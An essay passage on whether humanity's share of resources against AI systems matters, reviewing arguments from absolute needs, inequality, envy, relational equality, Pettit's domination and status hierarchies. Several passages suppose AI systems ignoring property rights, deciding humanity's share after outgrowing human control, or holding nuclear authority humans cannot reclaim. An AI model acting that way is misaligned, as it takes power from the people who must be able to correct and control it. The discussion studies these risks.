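*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* prefers the future in *AI 2040* to most others, but objects to making its inequality permanent. One reason concerns absolute needs. A person can only enjoy so many mansions, but living requires usable energy, and 1,000 galaxies contain roughly 1,000 times as much as one. If people can live for as long as their energy lasts, the owner of 1,000 galaxies will live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one.

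This is a serious challenge to formulas in which absolute wants have a ceiling. It also applies to humanity's share, although the post is about inequality among humans. The economy can grow 1,000-fold, but the reachable universe is finite. Once people and AI systems have claimed all of it, humans can't use any galaxy an AI system owns to stay alive. If 8 billion people divided 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get 2.5. If AI systems took 90% of the galaxies, each person would get a quarter of one. Someone who valued every additional year of life equally would consider that a tenth as good, even if they had no interest in status.

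Perhaps few people value years in this way. A quarter of a galaxy contains about 25 billion stars, and it isn't clear that anyone who had lived for trillions of years would want ten times as many more. But people who do want those extra years have a much stronger reason to preserve humanity's share than people who dislike being poorer than AI systems.

The other reason is how people would behave before the division. If present wealth determines who gets the stars, an extra dollar today is worth 4 million stars, so people would have good reason to take reckless risks, cut corners and oppose any safety measure that might delay their profits. The supplement similarly recognises that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share may spend the crucial years competing for position instead of reducing risks. Its reward for altruism is meant to help, but the post argues that people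 facing permanent inequality would rather accumulate wealth than rely on a prize for good behaviour.

To prevent a permanent underclass, the post suggests making claims to space inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Many countries ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. An inalienable claim would guarantee each person a minimum number of galaxies. It would also protect humanity's share, because humans could not sell their claims to AI systems. However, it would block trades that both sides wanted, such as a dying person giving half a galaxy for a cure they could get no other way.

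### Whose share each argument is about

| Argument | Whose share is at stake | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler: growth makes greed a worse bet | Any rival's | Absolute needs |
| Laine: money replaces human talent | People without capital, among humans | Power |
| Trammell and Patel: early investors stay ahead | A person's, among humans | Mainly standing and fairness |
| Alexander: a moon is enough | A person's, among humans | Absolute needs |
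| *AI 2040*: one country could outgrow another | A country's, among humans | Power |
| *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*: galaxies buy years of life | A person's, and by extension humanity's | Absolute needs |
| The same post: people scramble before a freeze | A person's, among humans | Standing and absolute needs |
| Yudkowsky: AI systems may ignore property rights | Humanity's, against AI systems | Power |

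None of these writers argues that people would lose standing because AI systems owned more than they did. They raise concerns about standing only where the rivals are human, and their concerns about AI systems' holdings are about power or absolute needs. This is weak evidence about what people would feel, because in most of these scenarios AI systems serve human owners, so there is no rich AI system to envy.

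### What freezing shares would freeze

If each person's share of all resources stays fixed, everyone's wealth grows in the same proportion and nobody's rank changes. Someone who starts with a thousandth of a neighbour's wealth will always have a thousandth of it, however much the economy grows.

Share preservation as an alignment goal is a weaker requirement than this, since it fixes only humanity's total share. Suppose three people own 60, 30 and 10 units, and AI systems own nothing. If the economy grows to 1,000 units, humanity keeps its whole share whether the three end up with 600, 300 and 100, which preserves their ranks, or with 200, 300 and 500, which reverses them. A guarantee for humanity as a whole also gives nobody a reason to scramble for wealth beforehand, because having been rich doesn't entitle anyone to a larger part.

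In practice, it might be hard to protect humanity's share without also protecting each owner's. In Taylor's model of strategy-stealing, humans keep their 99% of resources only because each of 99 human groups keeps its own 1%. A family that began with 50% and copied the same strategy would expect to keep 50%. Giving every present owner an equally good AI system therefore protects the richest humans' shares from other people as well as humanity's share from AI systems.

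Shares of wealth can still drift when property rights are secure. If two people start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of their wealth each year and the other spends 3%, the first will be about seven times as rich as the second after a century. This would favour people who save the most, and today's rich might be among them.

Taxes can instead shrink the share of wealth held by old fortunes. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander argues that voters might turn against "immortal unemployed plutocrats" and tax wealth until it grows more slowly than the economy. If fortunes grew by 3% a year after tax and the economy by 5%, an old fortune's share would fall by about 85% in a century, even if its owner spent nothing. Humanity's share would stay the same as long as the money went to other people. One commenter on the LessWrong post also expects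 redistribution to become more popular, because wealth would no longer reward hard work and few people would hope to become rich.

Another way to avoid fixing present ranks is to leave most resources unallocated. The LessWrong post suggests dividing only the space within 1,000 light-years now and holding a fair competition or civic process for each further 1,000 light-years. If stars were evenly spread, the first division would cover a thousandth of the stars within 10,000 light-years. One reader warned that people could copy themselves to win more in later rounds, and the author suggested counting all of a person's copies as one person.

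History gives some reason to wait. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage, when they had no maps and didn't know he had reached a new continent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, but warns that a country with a temporary lead could make its advantage permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. Governments would have to prevent this while they waited. They would also have to remain in charge, because if AI systems had become more powerful than humans by the later rounds, those systems could decide how much of the remaining space went to humanity.

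## Moral arguments on whether desires for standing should count

Even if surveys found that people mind AI systems being richer than they are, alignment researchers would still have to decide whether an AI should act on that feeling. Some moral philosophers would say it should ignore envy, while others think that ranking below someone can wrong a person even if they feel no envy.

### An impossible task

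Phil Goetz, a writer on "friendly AI" (an early name for AI that serves what people value), drew the problem from the memoirs of film stars and producers. Some of the rich people in these books wanted the longest yacht, whatever its length. Goetz argued that satisfying ordinary wants would be hard for an AI but satisfying positional values would be impossible, because it can hardly raise one person's status without lowering someone else's. Giving everybody a Rolls-Royce, for example, would not change anybody's status.

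Goetz also argued against two ways an AI might avoid the problem. The first is to give everyone the pleasant feeling of being admired. Goetz thought that a conscious state depends on the whole computation behind it, so an AI that did this would have changed people's values or shut each of them in a private illusion. The second is to teach people to care less about status. Goetz objected that supporters of friendly AI insist on keeping the AI's own basic goals fixed so that it will preserve people's goals, which would be pointless if the AI "corrected" those goals first.

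The task is impossible only if the AI has to satisfy everyone completely. As one reader replied, people who will always lose status games might still much prefer to lose them in a better world. In the formula with a ceiling on absolute wants, if someone has no standing and gives it a weight of 0.4, their score rises from 0.30 to 0.59 when they become 100 times richer.

Goetz's argument also concerns humans who want to rank above other humans. If people instead want humanity to rank above AI systems, an AI could satisfy all 8 billion of them at once, and nobody would lose standing unless AI systems wanted it too.

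Other readers thought the desire might not survive reflection. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), meaning roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. One reader expected that a film star would see, on such reflection, that not everyone can rank high, and would accept a compromise. Another argued that people who worry about rank mostly fear that they are unsafe or unlovable without it, so correcting that mistaken belief would remove the worry without changing what they value. Goetz answered that this reader was just calling people with different values unhealthy. Both could be right about different people. The evidence that status is a fundamental motive concerns people as they are now, so we can't infer from it how many would still want to be ahead after correcting their mistakes.

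The reader who expected a compromise suggested that it might include "fake people" to fill the bottom of the ranking. If an AI created one such person for every human, all humans would be in the top half. This works only if people compare themselves with AI systems, which the argument from standing also assumes. If they do, poor and deferential AI systems could raise people's standing just as rich ones lower it. But someone who wants real admiration may get little from a machine built to admire them, and if the fake people could suffer, the AI would have created an underclass to raise humans' standing.

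### Keeping the existing ranking

The same reader also suggested something close to share preservation. Building such an AI may require the cooperation of people with high status, who would lose their lead if it gave everyone equal weight. The AI could therefore satisfy everyone's non-positional goals as fully as possible and preserve the existing ranking where goals are positional.

The proposal is a Pareto improvement on today, like growth at constant shares, because nobody loses standing and everybody gains something else. But it is less attractive to people who rank lower. Suppose Ann ranks first and Ben second, and first place is worth 1 and second place 0. The proposal gives Ann 1 and Ben 0 forever, while taking turns would give each of them 0.5 on average. The total is the same, so an AI that added up their satisfaction would have no reason to prefer Ann's permanent lead, and Ben would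 have a good reason to object to it.

The existing ranking has an advantage if people mind losing a place more than they enjoy gaining one. If Ann would lose 1.5 units of well-being by dropping to second and Ben would gain 1 by replacing her, the swap would lower their combined well-being. But if people get used to their positions, as Rayo and Becker's model implies, both the loss and the gain would fade.

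Ben could also ask how Ann came to be first. Another participant in the discussion mentioned Kim Jong Il, then the ruler of North Korea, who kept the country closed even though opening it would have made him and his people richer. Others pointed out that he already had plenty, including about 20,000 films. An AI that preserved the existing ranking would make his subjects rich but keep him above them.

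The reader who made the proposal presented it as a concession in exchange for powerful people's cooperation. Ben might sensibly accept it if he would otherwise get nothing. But once Ann can no longer block the project, the proposal gives no further reason to keep her ahead.

Applied to AI systems, the rule would keep humanity first. That requires less than preserving humanity's share, since 51% of resources is enough against a single AI bloc. AI systems would be in Ben's position. They lose nothing from the ranking if they don't want standing, but if they do, they have the same objection as Ben.

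### Leaving some preferences out

The economist John Harsanyi thought that social decisions should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Ben gives me a reason to help him get what he wants, but it cannot oblige me to help him hurt Ann out of spite. Ben remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

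In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin instead drew the line between personal preferences, which are about what I get, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, swimmers' preferences get extra weight because others approve of swimmers. Racists' wishes that black people have less are a much worse case. Counting either kind of wish would make a person's claims depend on how much others like them, which Dworkin considered incompatible with treating people as equals.

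A desire for standing combines both kinds of preference. If I want twice my neighbour's income, my wish is partly about my income and partly about my neighbour's. Abel's formula, applied to humanity's share, shows what excluding the external part would do. Since a share is the amount *x* divided by the total *T*, the formula simplifies to

*U* = *x*/*T*^γ

and without the external part only *x* remains. At the Costa Rican students' average weight, the exclusion raises the value of the opening example from about 4.5 times today's to 100 times, and humanity's share no longer affects the result.

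Critics find such exclusions arbitrary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that a town that counts the non-swimmers' wishes still counts each person only once, and that ignoring those wishes would give the non-swimmers too little weight. Dworkin's rule also excludes generous wishes, such as a stranger's hope that a poor family gets a house.

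Harsanyi's rule is less sweeping, but applying it requires judging people's motives. Hemenway's son, who wanted the same number of presents as the other boy, may have been envious or may have wanted fairness. Wanting to be first doesn't always involve ill will, since a sprinter can want to win and still hope that the other runners do well. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill convincingly excludes spite but doesn't clearly exclude the sprinter's ambition.

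Exclusion also has a practical argument in its favor. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one version of Yudkowsky's proposal, called PCEV, gives some people a lot of extra power specifically because they value hurting others. An invented example shows how bargaining can have this effect. Suppose the AI will follow Ann's plan or Ben's, chosen by a coin toss, unless they agree on something else. Ann's plan gives her 10 points and Ben none. If Ben's plan gives him 10 and Ann none, each can expect 5 without a deal. But if Ben is spiteful and his plan leaves Ann at −100, she can expect −45, so she would accept almost any terms he offered.

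#### When the rival is a machine

Harsanyi's and Dworkin's arguments for excluding desires for standing both depend on who is harmed. If AI systems have no feelings or interests, a wish that they own less is not malice towards anyone, and satisfying it does not deny any person equal respect. The arguments would then give much weaker grounds for excluding this wish than for excluding a wish to be richer than the neighbours.

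Supporters of the argument from standing have plenty of evidence that people want to be ahead of other humans, but these are the desires that Harsanyi and Dworkin have most reason to exclude. Their objections apply least to a desire to be ahead of AI systems, but nobody has shown that many people have that desire.

If AI systems do have interests, the moral objection applies again, and the desire to outrank them has a bad historical precedent. W. E. B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) that poorly paid white workers in the American South received a "public and psychological wage" from their higher standing over black people. Ranking above AI systems could similarly comfort people at the bottom of human society. Whether that is harmless depends on whether AI systems can be wronged by being ranked lower.

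### Giving standing a small say

An AI could also count these desires but give them little weight. Wei Dai has suggested this, using the idea of a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each of a person's values has delegates. Dai thinks positional drives should have some delegates, who get their way when this does little harm to the person's other values.

This rule would favour share preservation in some of the cases in the opening section. Suppose humans hold 100 units whether AI systems own 900 or nothing. If the extra 900 do no good for anyone, forgoing them loses nothing, so the delegates for standing should win. But if keeping humanity's share at 100% limits growth to fivefold, leaving humans with 5 units instead of 100, the other delegates should win easily.

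But small concessions can add up. If the delegates for standing win a hundred separate votes that each cost 1% of humanity's remaining wealth, humans end up with about 37% of what they could have had. The parliament would need to limit the total cost as well as the cost of each vote.

Dai made the suggestion in passing, while proposing a stranger reason to pursue status. Some theories imply that people's experiences can differ in "measure", or how much they count in reality. If the winner of a contest gains 10 points and has a measure of 2, while the loser loses 10 and has a measure of 1, the weighted total is +10. One reader doubted that two people in the same conversation could differ in measure, since both are parts of one interaction. Another could imagine a human talking to an AI model whose measure was zero. Humans could then gain standing over AI systems without any loss that mattered.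 People could also reach that conclusion more simply, by believing that the AI systems feel nothing.

### Being ranked below others without envying them

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift also defended a concern with relative position that has nothing to do with envy, in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). They use "positional goods" in much the same sense as Frank. Education is partly a positional good, because employers compare applicants.

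In a hypothetical example, Ann has six years of training, Ben has three, and they compete for one job. If their chances are proportional to their training, Ben's chance is one in three. If Ann had only three years, his chance would be one in two, even though his own training would be the same. Ben's complaint is about his prospects, so he can have it even if he likes Ann and wishes her well.

#### The levelling-down objection

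The example bears on the levelling-down objection to equality. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though this wouldn't help anyone who was already blind. Many people find that absurd. Brighouse and Swift answer that with positional goods, taking something from the better-off can help the worse-off in absolute terms, as it helps Ben. Someone who wants only to help the worst-off, and doesn't value equality in itself, could therefore support it. Levelling down still does some harm, though, because Ann would have learned useful things in those three years.

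For humanity and AI systems, levelling down could mean destroying the AI systems' 900 units while humans keep their 100. If those units would have driven up the price of land, humans benefit just as Ben does. If not, the only humans who benefit are those who dislike being poorer than AI systems. In that case, anyone who follows Harsanyi in ignoring envy may have to say that the policy helps nobody. Those who count the dislike can say that the policy helps the people who feel it, but must then explain why destroying a rich neighbour's house would not be good for the same reason.

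Holding the economy to fivefold growth is harder to defend, because it makes the people it is supposed to benefit much poorer.

Making people more equal can also intensify competition between them. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* models people who care about their rank in spending on a visible good, and finds that the poor are worse off in a more equal society. This is probably because when incomes are close together, a person can overtake many others by spending a little more, so everyone has to spend more to keep their place. If humans and AI systems competed in this way, a narrow gap between them could create more pressure to spend than a wide gap that nobody hoped to close.

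#### Equality as a relationship

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppression rather than correct every piece of bad luck. In her view, society should guarantee everyone the means to live as an equal citizen, including education, a place in the economy and a say in politics. Once everyone has these, she argued, further differences in income are not very troubling in themselves.

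This argument supports a guaranteed minimum rather than a fixed share. Humans with 100 units each and secure political rights would have no complaint about AI systems with 900, unless the AI systems could use their wealth to weaken those rights. In that case, limits on political spending might be enough. The right to vote would matter more, because if 72 billion AI systems could vote alongside 8 billion humans, humans would have 10% of the votes however much property they owned.

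Niko Kolodny gives relative position a more basic role in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be beneath another because the other has more power or authority over them, or because people treat the other with more regard. They still have a complaint if their superior is kind or their own income is high. But the claim concerns other natural persons, so it doesn't obviously apply to AI systems. The weather can ruin people's plans without making them its social inferiors. An AI system resembles a person more than the weather does, but outperforming a human does not by itself make that human its inferior in Kolodny's sense.

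If AI systems did become persons in the relevant sense, relational equality would count against human dominance as much as against AI dominance. The equality is between individuals, so humanity's proper share would depend on the number of individuals on each side. With 8 billion humans and 72 billion AI persons, dividing power equally among them would give humanity 10%. Relational equality could therefore justify a fall in humanity's share that counts as a loss under the argument from standing.

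#### Domination

An argument in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) applies more easily to AI systems. Pettit holds that people are unfree if another party can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood.

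To dominate people in this sense, an AI system would have to be an agent that could override their choices without anyone being able to stop it, but it would not have to be conscious. The AI systems in *AI 2040* get the final say over nuclear weapons, and they might use it only to prevent disasters. Pettit would ask whether humans could take that authority back if they disagreed with how the systems used it.

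Wealth is only loosely connected with domination. Humans who owned everything would still be dominated if their police and power supplies depended on AI systems they couldn't control, whereas humans who owned 1% would not be dominated if they could reliably shut the AI systems down.

Pettit describes two ways to prevent domination. With "reciprocal power", the parties have similar enough resources to defend themselves against each other. With "constitutional provision", an authority stops anyone from interfering with others at will, without becoming a dominating power itself. Reciprocal power would give humanity a reason to keep a large share of power, and perhaps of the wealth that pays for it. Pettit prefers constitutional provision, which needs laws and controls that work even when one side is much stronger.

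That preference is harder to act on if the AI systems are much more capable than any human. Courts and police can restrain a rich person because they command more force. To restrain a superintelligence, humans might need a second one, which they would also have to control. Without reliable controls, the case for humans keeping a large share of power would be stronger, even for people who didn't care where they ranked.

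### Many rankings

People could also get more standing without anyone having to preserve a share of resources. Robert Nozick discusses this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 basketball shots in 150 tries, while everyone else can make only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good, until the professional player Jerry West arrives. Nozick concludes that people judge how well they do something by how well others do it. Nobody takes pride in having thumbs or being able to speak, because nearly everyone has these traits. He thinks the best way to avoid large differences in self-esteem is for people to value many different things and disagree about which matter most.

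Guzey calculates in *Hierarchies of Status* that if everyone plays one game, half of them are above average. If they play two games that require independent skills, 75% are above average in at least one, and with three games, 87.5% are. In practice, people who are good at one thing are often good at others. If two normally distributed skills have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for two games falls from 75% to 67%.

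Friedman observes in *The Economics of Status* that because each person has their own values, two people can each see their own status as higher than the other's. A musician and a banker could each feel ahead of the other without either being mistaken about the other's talent or income.

#### Is there a ranking of rankings?

In 2006, the political writer Will Wilkinson used the same idea to argue that governments need not do anything about competition for status, because although each race has only one winner, there is no limit to the number of races. Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, replied that people also rank the races. A world-class Scrabble player gets little respect from people who don't play Scrabble, while a world-class footballer gets invited to parties. Someone who is a hero in an online game but despised at work will know that their standing at work counts for more.

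Wilkinson answered that people feel status through the praise and attention of those around them. The quarterback of a champion high-school team in Texas feels that he has very high status, and Peyton Manning, then one of the best professional quarterbacks, doesn't diminish that feeling unless he is in the room. People also don't agree on whether Manning ranks above the Chief Justice. In the comments under his own post, Farrell conceded that people disagree about the overall ranking, but maintained that adding more status races can make everyone happy only if the races are unconnected.

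In *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, Sanchez (2006) recalled that the hippies, skaters, computer nerds and drama students at his high school each thought their own group was the coolest. But he also saw that comparing themselves with their peers can make people feel worse. Billionaires, for example, may envy the few billionaires who have several times as much.

Farrell's objection is strong when a high rank in one thing, such as wealth, brings many practical advantages. Chris Bertram, commenting on Farrell's post, noted that many of Hirsch's positional goods, such as houses in beautiful places, are simply good to have. Winning a Scrabble tournament doesn't help someone who has been outbid for such a house. Wilkinson's account is more plausible for people who mainly want respect from those they know, and it fits the evidence that people compare themselves mostly with colleagues and friends.

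#### Smaller communities

Yudkowsky's *Dunbar's Function* (2008) considers the size of the group rather than the number of status games. Its title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. Humans evolved in small bands, where many people could hope to be the best at something, but now they see the best of billions of people on screens.

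If skills are independent, a given member of a group of 50 has a better-than-even chance of being the best at one when there are at least 35 skills. That takes 104 skills in a group of 150, and about 5.5 billion in a single world ranking of 8 billion people. Smaller communities make it far easier for people to excel, provided that members pay more attention to one another than to the outside world. But living this way could mean less contact with strangers and fewer people to learn from, drawbacks that extra wealth doesn't have.

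A group can also be too small, since a ranking needs enough players to be interesting and enough people who care about the result. Another of Farrell's readers, who played the board game Go, described American clubs with too few members to give anyone an even match.

If people ranked themselves against AI systems that were better than every human at every skill, neither forming smaller communities nor inventing more games would help them gain standing. But people can exclude AI systems from the comparison. Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades, and players still compete for the human world championship. Leagues and communities for humans only could give people as much standing among themselves whether humanity owned 10% of the world's resources or all of them. They would not satisfy someone who wanted humanity itself to come first, because that desire depends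 on how humanity ranks against AI systems.
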